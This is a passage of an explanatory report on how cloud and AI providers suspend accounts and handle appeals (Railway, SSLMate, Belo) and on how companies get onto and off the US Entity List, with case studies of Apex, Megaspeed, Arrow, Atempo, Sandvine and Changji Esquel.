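Railway says that Google suspended it "incorrectly", through an automated action that affected many accounts, without first contacting individual customers. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ covered the case. The quick reversal supports Railway's version, because a provider that still believed it had caught an abuser would be unlikely to restore access within minutes. But it is not proof, and a commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that there was a real explanation nobody wanted to reveal.

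TechRadar gave the fullest account of Google's side. It reported, without naming a source, that Google had seen a surge of abuse across many accounts, mainly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users that they might be locked out. Attackers often hijack cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the victim's expense.

The claim about warnings conflicts with Railway's report. Both could be true if Google sent a warning to an address that nobody at Railway was reading, or if it warned only other customers in the same sweep. Railway also runs programs that its users upload, so a user could have been mining cryptocurrency without Railway's knowledge. Nobody has said this happened. If it did, Google could have asked Railway to remove that user, or stopped only the machines involved.

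Google had promised years earlier to be more careful with established customers. In 2018 a customer complained that Google had shut down its whole system without warning and would delete it unless someone resolved the problem within three business days. 9to5Google quotes the customer asking what would have happened if the card holder had been on leave. In *Improving our account management policies to better support customers* (2018), Google Cloud responded that it would no longer automatically suspend customers for suspected fraud if they paid by invoice or had an active relationship with its sales team.

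Railway, with its account manager and large bills, looks like the kind of customer Google had in mind. But the promise covered only fraud, so it didn't apply to a sweep against mining. It was also limited to customers who complied with Google's acceptable use policy. Because Google decides who complies, the promise does little for a customer wrongly accused of breaking that policy.

### Why Google restored the account quickly

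Railway spends more than $10 million a year with Google, according to Sharwood, while The Stack reports about $2 million a month. Few customers can match that. The spending may explain why Google reversed the suspension quickly, though the timing makes this less certain.

Railway filed a ticket and contacted its account manager at 22:22, and regained access seven minutes later. But Saraceno told Sharwood that Google's support team took an hour to engage and that Railway's contacts at Google were "confused". On its status page, Railway reported a direct escalation to Google at 22:43, after access had been restored. If those details are right, Google may have noticed the mistake in its sweep and begun reversing it before its staff dealt with Railway's complaint. The account manager may have mattered more in the following hours, when Railway needed help with disks and networking.

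Sharwood's story appeared seven hours after Google reversed the suspension, so press coverage cannot have caused the reversal. Publicity may have encouraged Google to look into the cause of the suspension afterwards.

Customers suspended in a mass error have an advantage over a customer suspended alone, because the provider will probably notice the error through its own monitoring and the many complaints. A single mistaken suspension looks the same as a correct one until somebody reads the appeal.

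### What a small developer gets

Twelve days before Railway's outage, a Google community manager posted advice for suspended customers in *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process* (ErikaB, 2026). According to the post, appeals sometimes take up to three weeks, although Google's stated aim is two business days. Ordinary support staff cannot see the status of an appeal. An incomplete appeal causes delay, and sending a second one can put the customer back in the queue. Customers must explain what caused the problem and how they fixed it, which is difficult if they did nothing wrong and don't know what Google detected.

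In April, Google suspended one developer's project because it suspected that someone had hijacked it. He had about 1,200 paying users, many of them students preparing for exams. The developer, fernandoredondo (2026), wrote in *Suspended Google Cloud Project* that he had removed the exposed credentials and appealed, but had no answer after nine days. Google's suspicion may well have been justified, since he had exposed credentials. The delay is harder to justify, because he had already done what Google asks of a hacked customer.

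Andrew Ayer's small company, SSLMate, manages security certificates for websites, and Google has suspended it three times. The first time, in 2024, support staff told him to write from the email address on the account, but Google had disabled that address and his message bounced. They also asked for project numbers that he could look up only by logging in. *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (Ayer, 2025) describes two more suspensions, on consecutive Fridays in the autumn of 2025. Two days after he appealed the last one, he received an automated message saying that Google had now suspended his access completely. Google restored it the following Monday, shortly after his post reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

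Google reversed all three suspensions but never told Ayer the reason for any of them, so he had no way to prevent the next one. An explanation can be more useful to a customer than a fast reversal, because it may reveal a setting to change or a mistaken assumption to correct. It also gives the provider a reason to fix its detection system instead of repeatedly clearing the same customer.

The Hacker News post may have helped Ayer, though the timing could be a coincidence. Publicity had a clearer effect in a November 2026 case, which involved a personal Google account rather than rented computing. Noah Dunnagan, who works at Railway, posted that Google had banned his account. Google had suggested in its message that a bot might have created the account, according to Ammon News' *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*. Millions of people saw his post, a Google DeepMind employee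 publicly promised to fix the problem, and Dunnagan had the account back within a day. Sharma (2026) points out in *A Google account ban just went viral* that most people have only the appeal form.

Google called that ban a mistake, blamed the systems it uses to detect hijacked accounts, and said it would let more users clear themselves with a code sent to their phone. A code is a sensible remedy when the doubt is about identity, but it would not help a cloud customer accused of mining cryptocurrency or training a dangerous model.

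A ban on a personal account can also shut down rented machines, because a Google Cloud project stops if its only owner loses their account. Google Cloud recommends adding a second owner, since one active owner is enough to keep the project running. This is free and is worthwhile for a startup whose founder set everything up under one login.

### Anthropic's suspension of Belo's Claude accounts

In April 2026 Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts belonging to a company called Belo. Belo lost access to Claude, a model that runs on computers Anthropic controls. It had not rented chips from Anthropic, and the cutoff did not stop any of Belo's servers or training runs. But the procedure was much like the one a small cloud customer gets when its provider suspends it.

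Anthropic emailed Belo to say the company had broken its usage policy, but did not say which rule or how. Belo could appeal only through a web form. Access returned after 15 hours, and the only explanation was that the suspension had been a false positive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, had complained publicly, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would have acted as quickly if he hadn't. Other users said they had been filling in the same form for months.

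Lifting a suspension comes closer to repairing the damage when a customer rents access to a model. Belo had no disks to reattach or network to rebuild, and its staff could presumably resume work once they could log in. They could also have used a competitor's model in the meantime, though without the conversation histories and integrations built up in Claude. The main loss was most of a day's work for 60 people.

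According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, individual subscribers banned under the company's usage policy can log in to export their data. Similar access would have helped Railway's users on the night of May 19. However, Anthropic sets no deadline for answering appeals and promises only to reply as soon as it can.

### How often appeals succeed

Anthropic publishes counts of its bans and appeals every six months. They cover access to its models, so they aren't direct evidence about cloud providers, but they give an idea of how appeals work at a very large scale. The counts below come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and its late 2025 edition, and the rates are calculated from them.

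| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

About one appeal in nine or ten succeeded in the first half of 2026. That rate doesn't measure the share of all bans that were wrong, because nobody appealed about 96% of them. Many of those accounts must have belonged to fraudsters who opened new ones instead. Others belonged to people who missed the email, didn't expect an answer or moved to a competitor.

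If the bans that people appealed were typical of all bans, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million were mistakes. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, only 42,000 were. The true number is probably between these, since innocent users have more reason to appeal than guilty ones. The 42,000 may include users who had broken a rule and got a second chance. The reviewers also work for Anthropic and will have rejected some valid appeals, so the published figures include some mistaken bans as correct ones.

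Bans and appeals each rose nearly eightfold between the two periods, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic (2025) reported 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans for the second half of 2024, a reversal rate of about 4%. The increase in that rate is hard to interpret because Anthropic may have started banning people on weaker evidence in 2026, which would be bad for customers, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, which would be good for them.

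Anthropic could narrow down the error rate by having reviewers recheck a random sample of bans that nobody appealed, so that the estimate doesn't depend on who complains. It could also report business accounts separately, because readers can't learn much about the risk to a company like Belo from a figure dominated by millions of individual accounts.

Google has not said how many accounts it suspended in the May 19 sweep that hit Railway, or how many of them it later restored. Those two numbers would give a rough idea of how often the automated suspensions were mistaken, and Google could publish them without revealing how it detects mining.

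## The Entity List and the listing of Apex and Megaspeed in November 2026

Google could restore Railway's account by itself, but a company on the US Entity List regains access to US-controlled goods only after several government departments agree. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, publishes the list. On November 23, 2026, it added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. They included Megaspeed, which rents out AI chips, and Apex, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Apex had paid Megaspeed for computing power.

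### Apex's contract with Megaspeed

Apex Enterprise Solutions dates from July 2023 and has its registered office in Singapore. It signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024, according to *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on corporate records reported by Bloomberg. On June 18, 2024, Apex paid Megaspeed up to $474 million in advance. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit and that Alibaba was renting AI computing power under the agreement. Young AI cloud companies often wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips.

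Megaspeed offered shares in Speedmatrix, its Malaysian subsidiary, as collateral for Apex's money. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) describes an agreement of the same date in which Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment to Apex. Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week of the payment.

These facts fit an ordinary prepaid contract, in which the provider uses the customer's deposit to buy equipment. They also fit a scheme in which a Chinese company paid for chips it could not legally import into China and kept a claim on the machines in case the deal collapsed. The payment records alone are not enough to tell which it was, because they do not show where the chips went or who used them.

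### Nvidia's "no sell" list

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed more than a year before the government listed it. According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing signs that it might be diverting chips. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its private "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police also inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but had announced no charges by the time of the listing.

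The two departments did not explain why Nvidia acted, or claim that they had ordered it to. The request for records would have given a cautious supplier enough reason to act. There is no public account of what Nvidia told Megaspeed, or whether Megaspeed could ask it to reconsider.

For the next 17 months, Megaspeed could not buy directly from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, yet there was no government decision for it to contest. If Nvidia had made a mistake, Megaspeed could only try to persuade Nvidia of that. A government inquiry can therefore lead a supplier to stop selling to a company without producing a decision that anyone has to justify.

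### What BIS gave as its reasons

BIS put the listing on public display on November 23, and it took effect the same day, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026), a Japanese news report. Besides Apex and Megaspeed, the listing covered Swiftdata, which owns Megaspeed, and four Malaysian and Thai companies in the Megaspeed group. Of the seven, only Apex had been a Megaspeed customer.

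The only reason BIS gave for listing all seven was a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorized users or uses. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not state that any of them had diverted a chip. BIS also did not identify the chips, sites or users it was worried about.

For Apex, the published rule contains only its name, an entry under Singapore and the shared reason. BIS did not mention the payment, the pledged equipment or Alibaba's ownership, and Bloomberg could not establish what findings had led to Apex's inclusion. The payment is an obvious possible reason, but Apex would have to guess whether BIS objected to the money, the collateral, the people who used the rented machines, or something that has never become public.

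BIS also described the companies, in standard wording that Liang quotes, as "acting contrary to" US security or foreign policy interests. A bank or supplier that read only that phrase might conclude that the government had found misconduct, when BIS's stated reason for the listing was a risk.

Alibaba called the listing erroneous and said it would pursue every legal avenue. It stated that Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions." Megaspeed has also denied wrongdoing. The Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) says the company told the Associated Press that Huang had left in August 2025 and that outside lawyers were conducting an internal investigation.

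Alibaba's denial does not fully answer the accusation. If Apex has never diverted a chip, that is evidence about the risk, but BIS can accept it and still believe that Apex might divert chips later or is financing someone else who might.

### The evidence that BIS needs

The test for a listing like this one has been much the same since 2008. There must be "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014).

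The "specific and articulable facts" standard requires more than a hunch. The Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), when it let police officers stop someone briefly on less evidence than they would need for an arrest. Unlike a police stop, which lasts minutes, a listing has no end date. Officials must be able to state the facts behind a listing, but the standard does not require them to tell the company.

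When BIS introduced the test, it gave five examples of conduct that could justify a listing. Three concern terrorism, the military strength of states that sponsor it, and conventional weapons. The fourth is obstructing an official check on how a buyer uses controlled goods. The fifth is conduct that risks breaking the export rules, where BIS could better prevent violations by reviewing shipments in advance. A suspected diversion of chips fits the fifth example most easily.

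The examples are not exhaustive, and the conduct need not involve US-controlled goods. Members of the public asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to limit the fifth example to imminent and serious violations. BIS refused in *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008), because how serious a violation is depends on the facts. It added that imminence is part of the test for a different measure, the temporary denial order.

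A test based on risk makes sense because no US agency can recover chips once they have been smuggled into China, and proof would often come too late. However, a company can rarely disprove a risk. Apex could show that a particular server is still in a Malaysian data center, but not that it will never be diverted.

### Why there was no prior notice

BIS adds a company to the Entity List by amending its regulations. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before adopting it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control rules from that requirement, and BIS relied on the exemption to list Apex and Megaspeed. No other rule required BIS to write to either company first.

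Giving Megaspeed a week's warning before its listing in November 2026, with a statement of the concerns and a chance to answer, would have added little risk. The usual argument for surprise is that a warned company would stock up on chips or move the ones it had, but Megaspeed had known since the inspection in June 2025 that BIS suspected it, so it had already had 17 months to do either.

Apex's surprise may have been genuine, because the joint statement published a week before the listing discussed Megaspeed and Nvidia but did not mention Apex or Alibaba. The public does not know whether investigators questioned Apex before the listing. If they did not, the government listed Apex without hearing its explanation of the contract that probably led to the listing.

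### How the departments vote

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List and who comes off. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry.

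When four departments vote, adding a company to the Entity List takes three votes and removing it takes all four, so any one department can block a removal. If the Treasury also votes, adding a company still takes three votes, but removing it takes all five. In a four-department vote, a department that opposed a listing and lost 3–1 would therefore have to persuade all three of the others to remove the company.

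The unanimity rule can greatly reduce the chance of removal even when most officials favor it. Suppose each of four departments independently had an 80% chance of supporting a company's removal. At least three would support it about 82% of the time, but all four would do so only about 41% of the time. Real departments share intelligence and influence one another, so the gap would probably be smaller.

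One argument for requiring unanimity is that a department may hold intelligence that the others have not fully weighed. Another is that wrongly removing a smuggler from the list could do more damage than wrongly restricting one trading company. But the committee lists companies on modest evidence and without hearing from them. A removal request may be the first time it reads the company's side, and a single department can reject the request.

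A department that loses a vote can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. The committee and the board decide by majority vote, so if three departments wanted to remove Apex from the list and one refused, any of the three could appeal and win. Apex could not appeal to them itself. It would need a department willing to put time and political capital into helping a subsidiary of a Chinese company.

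The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair first circulates a proposal, unless all the members agree to postpone. The procedure sets no deadline for circulating the proposal, which gives Commerce some control over timing and can also slow a removal. According to 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, the Financial Times and other outlets had reported that Commerce was delaying Megaspeed's listing. The Commerce and Justice Departments issued a joint statement to correct inaccurate reporting about the investigation, but it did not address the list.

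### Asking to come off the list

A listed company has had an express right to request its removal, or a change to its entry, since 2008. Some companies have left the list this way. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The company writes to the committee's chair, in English, and explains why BIS should remove or change the entry.
2. BIS reviews the request internally, with no published deadline.
3. The chair sends the request to the member departments, which have 30 days to vote unless they all agree to postpone.
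4. A department that disagrees with the result may appeal to the higher bodies.
5. A senior BIS official sends the company a written decision.
6. If the company has won, BIS publishes the change in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The listing stays in force until the last step, and the committee's 30-day deadline covers only one stage of the wait. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its published guidance that its own review may add to the time. If that review took four months, a company could wait five months for an answer even if the committee met its deadline.

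The written decision must state the outcome and that it is final, but it need not give reasons. The company cannot appeal to a more senior official at Commerce. The published procedure does not forbid a second request, but a company that never learned why the first one failed would not know what to change.

The committee is also supposed to review the whole list regularly and check whether the grounds for each entry still apply, so in principle it could remove Apex without a request. BIS planned annual reviews in 2008, but the current text requires only "regular" ones and gives companies no right to take part.

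### What Apex would have to file

The regulations don't require any particular evidence in a removal request, and BIS estimates that a request takes 15 hours to prepare. That might be realistic for a company mistaken for a smuggler with the same name, but Apex would have to explain a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars without knowing which part of it worried the committee.

It would make sense for Apex to start with the contract and an account of what the money paid for. Apex could then document how much computing power it received, which Alibaba teams used it, and for what. Because the committee's finding concerned risk, Apex would also have to address future risk. It could show that it had ended the arrangement and given up its claim on Speedmatrix's equipment, or offer outside audits of any future purchases of computing power.

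The most useful evidence would probably be an inventory matching the serial numbers of Megaspeed's chips to machines still in its data centers. Apex is unlikely to have one, because cloud customers do not normally track their provider's hardware. Apex would have to ask Megaspeed for one, and Megaspeed has good reasons not to share records while it is under criminal investigation.

The procedure gives Apex no right to see the evidence in the government's file, or even an unclassified summary of it. The published steps don't include a hearing or a meeting with the committee. The committee also doesn't have to disclose how each department voted, so Apex might never learn that a single department had blocked its removal.

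This is much less than Ralls won in the D.C. Circuit, which was access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Even a one-page summary would give Apex a specific concern to answer if it mentioned, for example, the pledged equipment.

### Why courts rarely review a listing

Fulmen and Rusaviainvest lost their Administrative Procedure Act cases over US sanctions, but judges examined the government's explanations. A company on the Entity List generally cannot get a judge to do that.

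Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act is the obstacle to challenging a listing in court. It exempts most decisions under the Act from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a judge lacks the usual power to review whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had enough evidence or overlooked an obvious explanation. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) also cites the section as authority for skipping public comment on export rules.

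Two kinds of claim remain, and the first is that BIS exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Changji Esquel Textile, a Chinese company that BIS had listed over alleged forced labor, argued that the Act did not allow listings on human rights grounds. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit upheld a refusal to suspend the listing, because the company had not shown that BIS was clearly violating a specific limit in the Act. This kind of claim is of little use to Apex, because preventing the diversion of advanced chips is plainly within the Act's purposes and Apex's complaint is that BIS got the facts wrong.

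Apex's other option is a constitutional claim, such as a denial of due process. It would first have to show that it has property or a presence in the United States, which is difficult for a Singapore company with a Cayman Islands parent. Alibaba has more connections to the country, but it isn't on the list, and a court might not let its subsidiary rely on those connections. BIS cannot use its test against US persons, so the test mostly applies to companies with the weakest constitutional rights.

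Before Commerce can impose a civil penalty under the Act for a past violation, it must notify the company and offer it a hearing on the record. Apex would have had more opportunity to defend itself if Commerce had accused it of breaking the law and tried to fine it.

Congress had reasons to limit lawsuits. Predicting who will divert chips depends on intelligence and foreign policy, which judges are poorly placed to assess, and a lawsuit could delay urgent controls. But secrecy does not by itself justify the exemption, because judges already read classified files in sanctions cases, as one did in Rusaviainvest's case. They could apply the same lenient review to the Entity List without second-guessing foreign policy. That review would at least catch a listing with no facts behind it.

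### What a listing blocks

The seven entries cover everything "subject to" the US export regulations, including goods in the United States, American products anywhere in the world, and some foreign products that contain US parts or depend on US technology. A supplier needs a license to export such an item to a listed company, to send it on from another country, or to transfer it within the same country. This applies whether the listed company is the buyer, the recipient, an intermediary or the end user. BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial, so it will refuse them unless there is a strong reason to approve.

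A listing is narrower than a full sanctions designation because it does not freeze a company's money or forbid Americans from doing business with it. The table applies these rules to the November listings.

| Transaction | Does the listing require a license? |
|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to Megaspeed | Yes |
| An American supplier sends Apex an office laptop | Yes |
| Speedmatrix hands its pledged Nvidia servers to Apex | Yes |
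| Megaspeed keeps running servers it already has | No |
| A customer pays Megaspeed for computing time | No |
| Alibaba buys American equipment for another subsidiary | No, unless Apex takes part |
| An American cloud provider rents Apex server time without sending it any controlled item | No |

The listing could make Apex's collateral almost worthless. If Speedmatrix defaulted, Apex could ordinarily claim the pledged equipment, but it would now need a license to receive any servers subject to US controls. Apex may therefore lose money on a contract it signed almost three years before the listing, and the removal procedure offers no compensation even if BIS later decides that the listing was wrong.

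### Whether a listing reaches rented compute

The Entity List controls the movement of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents a server uses it over a network while the chips stay in the data center. In a 2009 advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that supplying computing capacity is not in itself an export, though sending the customer controlled software to use with it would be. An American provider could therefore lawfully rent some computing time to Apex despite the listing. BIS has begun to close this gap. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), some chip shipments to overseas data centers need a license because of where the data center's customers are headquartered, whether or not those customers are on the list.

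A listed customer would probably lose its rented compute even where export law would let the service continue. A listing would put an AWS customer, for example, in breach of the standard agreement. A provider would also have to check every software download and support request for controlled items. Many providers would find it cheaper to close the account, and the customer would then lose its service through a private decision that BIS did not require and would not review.

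A listing affects compute more directly when it names the provider. Megaspeed may keep its existing servers running, but it now needs licenses for new chips, replacement parts and any controlled software. As machines fail, it will have less computing power to rent out. This will affect its other customers even if nobody suspects them of anything, and they have no right to file a removal request on Megaspeed's behalf.

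### Companies that a listed company owns

On September 29, 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) notes that this Affiliates Rule took effect immediately and also covered companies owned by parties on a separate list of military end users. Previously, a listed company could set up an unlisted subsidiary and buy through it.

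The rule adds together the shares of different listed owners. If one listed company owns 30% of a data center business and another owns 25%, their combined 55% brings the business under the restrictions. The restrictions also apply through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the restrictions cover both, even though the listed company's indirect stake in the third is only 25%.

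Restrictions do not pass from a subsidiary to its owner. Apex's listing would therefore not restrict Alibaba or its other subsidiaries under the rule, but it would restrict any foreign company in which Apex held at least half the shares.

Companies caught this way do not appear on the list by name, so a company could first learn that the restrictions applied to it when a supplier refused its order. The supplier would have had to work out who owned the company, perhaps from incomplete foreign records. If the supplier got the ownership percentage wrong, the company could correct the mistake by producing its share register, without involving BIS.

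A company that really is half-owned by listed companies needs a decision from the committee. Under the version of the regulations published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, it may ask the committee to change its owner's entry to exclude it. This takes a unanimous vote, as removing an entry does. The company would also have to show that it posed little risk despite its owner, although the committee might have listed the owner on evidence that neither the company nor the owner had seen.

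The rule and this request route are both suspended. In November 2025 BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year as part of a US-China trade deal, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS extended it through January 10, 2027. BIS gave no reason in the extension notice, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the continuing truce. BIS also wrote that it had not yet considered public comments on the original rule.

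Trade talks have therefore given affiliates of listed companies more relief than they could have won through individual requests, and none of them had to prove that it was harmless. But unless BIS acts again, the restrictions will return after January 10, and affiliates may then need a license to buy American chips.

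## What happened to companies that asked to leave the Entity List

Apex can ask the End-User Review Committee to remove it from the list, but BIS expects few companies to do so. US agencies that collect information from the public must estimate how much work this causes, and BIS has published estimates for removal requests. *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, an undated notice, and *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) both estimate 5 requests a year, each taking 3 hours. The latest notice, the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), estimates 20 requests a year, each taking 15 hours.

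These are planning estimates, not counts of requests received. They also cover BIS's Unverified List, which names foreign parties that BIS has been unable to check. BIS did not explain why it expected four times as many requests in 2026. One possible reason is the Affiliates Rule, which let unlisted subsidiaries request changes to their owners' entries, though BIS had suspended that rule by the time of the notice.

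Even 20 requests a year is very few. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS added 143 entities between March and October 2025, about seven times the number of requests it expects in a year. The full list has well over a thousand entries, some dating from 2001. If all 20 requests came from companies on the Entity List, fewer than 2% of listed companies would make a request in any year.

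Some companies presumably don't ask to be removed because BIS was right about them. Others may buy little from the United States or expect a refusal. Asking also means giving business records to BIS, which can open an investigation. That could deter even an innocent company if it doesn't know what BIS suspects.

Miller & Chevalier counted only one removal from March 2025 through June 2026. Outsiders can't tell how many companies asked or what share BIS refused, because BIS publishes removals in the Federal Register but sends each refusal only to the company. Anthropic publishes the number of appeals it receives and the number of bans it overturns, so readers can calculate a success rate. BIS could publish the same figures for removal requests without revealing any intelligence.

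The dates are public for four companies that tried to get off the list.

| Company | Listed | Outcome | Time since listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow China | October 8, 2025 | BIS lifted the restrictions by letter on October 17 and published the removal on November 10 | 9 days |
| Sandvine | February 2024 | Removal took effect on October 23, 2024 | About 8 months |
| Atempo | September 12, 2025 | Removal took effect on August 21, 2026 | Just over 11 months |
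| Changji Esquel | July 22, 2020 | Still on the list when it lost in the D.C. Circuit on July 19, 2022 | Almost 2 years without removal |

### Removals based on new information

Arrow Electronics is a Colorado distributor of electronic components that had $28 billion in sales in 2024. In October 2025, BIS added its Chinese trading company and a Hong Kong company with six aliases to the Entity List. BIS had traced American parts in drones used by Iran-backed groups to sales tied to these companies. Ten days later, Freifeld, a Reuters reporter, wrote that BIS was reversing the decision.

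Part of the problem was confusion about which companies belonged to Arrow. The main name in the Hong Kong entry was Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong) Co., Ltd. Arrow's spokesman first described that company as a subsidiary, then said it had no connection with Arrow, although the six aliases did. BIS removed the Chinese company and the aliases but left the Hong Kong company on the list.

In *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), BIS said it based the removal on information about how the aliases were related to Arrow China and on commitments from all the parties to improve their export compliance. It did not indicate which mattered more. BIS concluded that the parties did not pose a significant risk, but it did not call the listing a mistake or withdraw its finding about the drone parts.

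Company records can usually settle a question about corporate relationships, which helps explain the speed of the decision. BIS might have avoided some of the trouble by asking Arrow beforehand, although the spokesman's first answer suggests that Arrow would have needed time to check. Arrow also had a large American parent company that could get officials' attention in Washington. There is no evidence that this sped up the decision, but a small trading company in Malaysia would not have had the same advantage.

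BIS can also provide relief before it publishes a removal. Its letter let Arrow resume shipments more than three weeks before the formal change. Such a letter could help any company that the committee has agreed to remove, but the published procedure does not require BIS to send one.

BIS gave much less explanation when it removed Atempo, a Turkish company. In *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), it had accused Atempo of working with another Turkish company, EB Teknoloji, to conceal shipments of American goods to Russia, mainly electronic components of kinds that Russia needs for weapons. BIS applied a policy of denial to Atempo, which is stricter than the presumption of denial for Apex and Megaspeed.

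Learn Laws' *U.S. Commerce Department Removes Turkish Entity From Export Control Entity List* (2026), an article from a compliance training company, reports that the committee voted unanimously to remove Atempo. The committee relied on information that BIS had received through the request procedure but did not publish. Atempo may have shown that BIS had listed it by mistake after confusing it with another company. It may instead have changed, either by cutting its ties with EB Teknoloji or by promising to check its customers more carefully.

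A bank that looks up Atempo will find a detailed accusation from 2025 and an unexplained removal from 2026, and may decide not to do business with the company. Other listed companies can't learn from the case, because they don't know what evidence persuaded the committee. The date of Atempo's request is not public, so it is also unclear how much of the 11 months BIS spent on its review.

### Sandvine's removal after reform

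Sandvine, a Canadian company, sells deep packet inspection technology, which lets a network operator examine internet traffic and block some of it. BIS accused Sandvine of supplying this technology to the Egyptian government, which used it to block news sites and target political figures and human rights activists, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removing Canadian Tech Firm From Entity List After Compliance Reforms* (2024).

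Sandvine won removal from the Entity List by changing its business rather than disproving the accusation. It hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to identify changes and make its case to US officials. It then got new owners and leaders, created a committee to vet sales on ethical grounds, and added human rights experts to its management. By the time of its removal, it had left 32 countries it considered undemocratic and was leaving another 24.

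Sandvine said it made these changes in consultation with the Commerce and State Departments. It could therefore discuss with officials what would satisfy them, an opportunity the published procedure does not offer. This made it much easier to ask for removal. Without that guidance, Apex might give up a profitable business and still not address the concern that led to its listing.

BIS treated Sandvine's removal as a success for the Entity List. In *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), a senior official, Matthew Borman, called the removal a clear example of how the list can "shape corporate behavior". BIS did not suggest that the listing had been wrong.

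Some of the reforms were still promises when BIS removed Sandvine from the list. The company had said it would end service to its Egyptian customers by March 31, 2025, more than five months later. Access Now, a digital rights group that had urged the government to act against Sandvine, argued in *Proceed with caution* (2024) that BIS should not change the list based on a press release. It asked for published removal criteria and a probation period with public reports, after which the government could relist a company that broke its promises. BIS promised that the two departments would monitor Sandvine closely, but it did not announce a schedule or public reports.

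Probation might also help companies that deserve to come off the list. A department that worries about taking a smuggler off the list may be more willing to vote yes if the committee can easily reverse the removal. Because removal requires a unanimous vote, persuading one reluctant department can decide the case.

### Changji Esquel's vote, lawsuit and defeat

Changji Esquel operates a spinning mill in Xinjiang, where the US government has found that China subjects Uyghurs and other minorities to forced labor. Its parent, Esquel Group of Hong Kong, is one of the world's biggest shirtmakers. BIS listed Changji and ten other Chinese companies in July 2020 over human rights abuses. Changji denied using forced labor and petitioned for removal, then sued in July 2021.

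A few weeks after the suit began, the committee voted to remove Changji, subject to conditions, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nike's former supplier Esquel Group scores a rare win*. The lawsuit may have prompted the vote, but the committee may already have been close to a decision. Esquel declined to describe the conditions, and BIS did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

Since removal requires a unanimous vote, every participating department must have accepted that Changji could leave the list on some terms, but the two sides had not agreed on them by the end of August. According to *Hong Kong shirtmaker Esquel Group resumes lawsuit*, also in the South China Morning Post, Esquel complained that the government could not provide a "concrete timeline" for the removal. The committee's 30-day deadline applies only to its vote, so it does not help a company that has won the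 vote and is still negotiating.

Esquel also said that US customs officers had held many shipments from its factories outside China that month. The Entity List restricts what a company may buy from American suppliers, not what it may sell to American customers, so the listing did not authorize these holds. Customs officers have separate powers over goods made with forced labor, so removal from the Entity List would not necessarily have solved Esquel's problems at the border.

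Changji then went back to court and asked for an injunction. Judge Reggie Walton refused it in 2021, and the D.C. Circuit upheld his decision the following July. Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, wrote for the court that Changji had to satisfy three conditions:

1. Congress had ruled out judicial review only by implication, not expressly.
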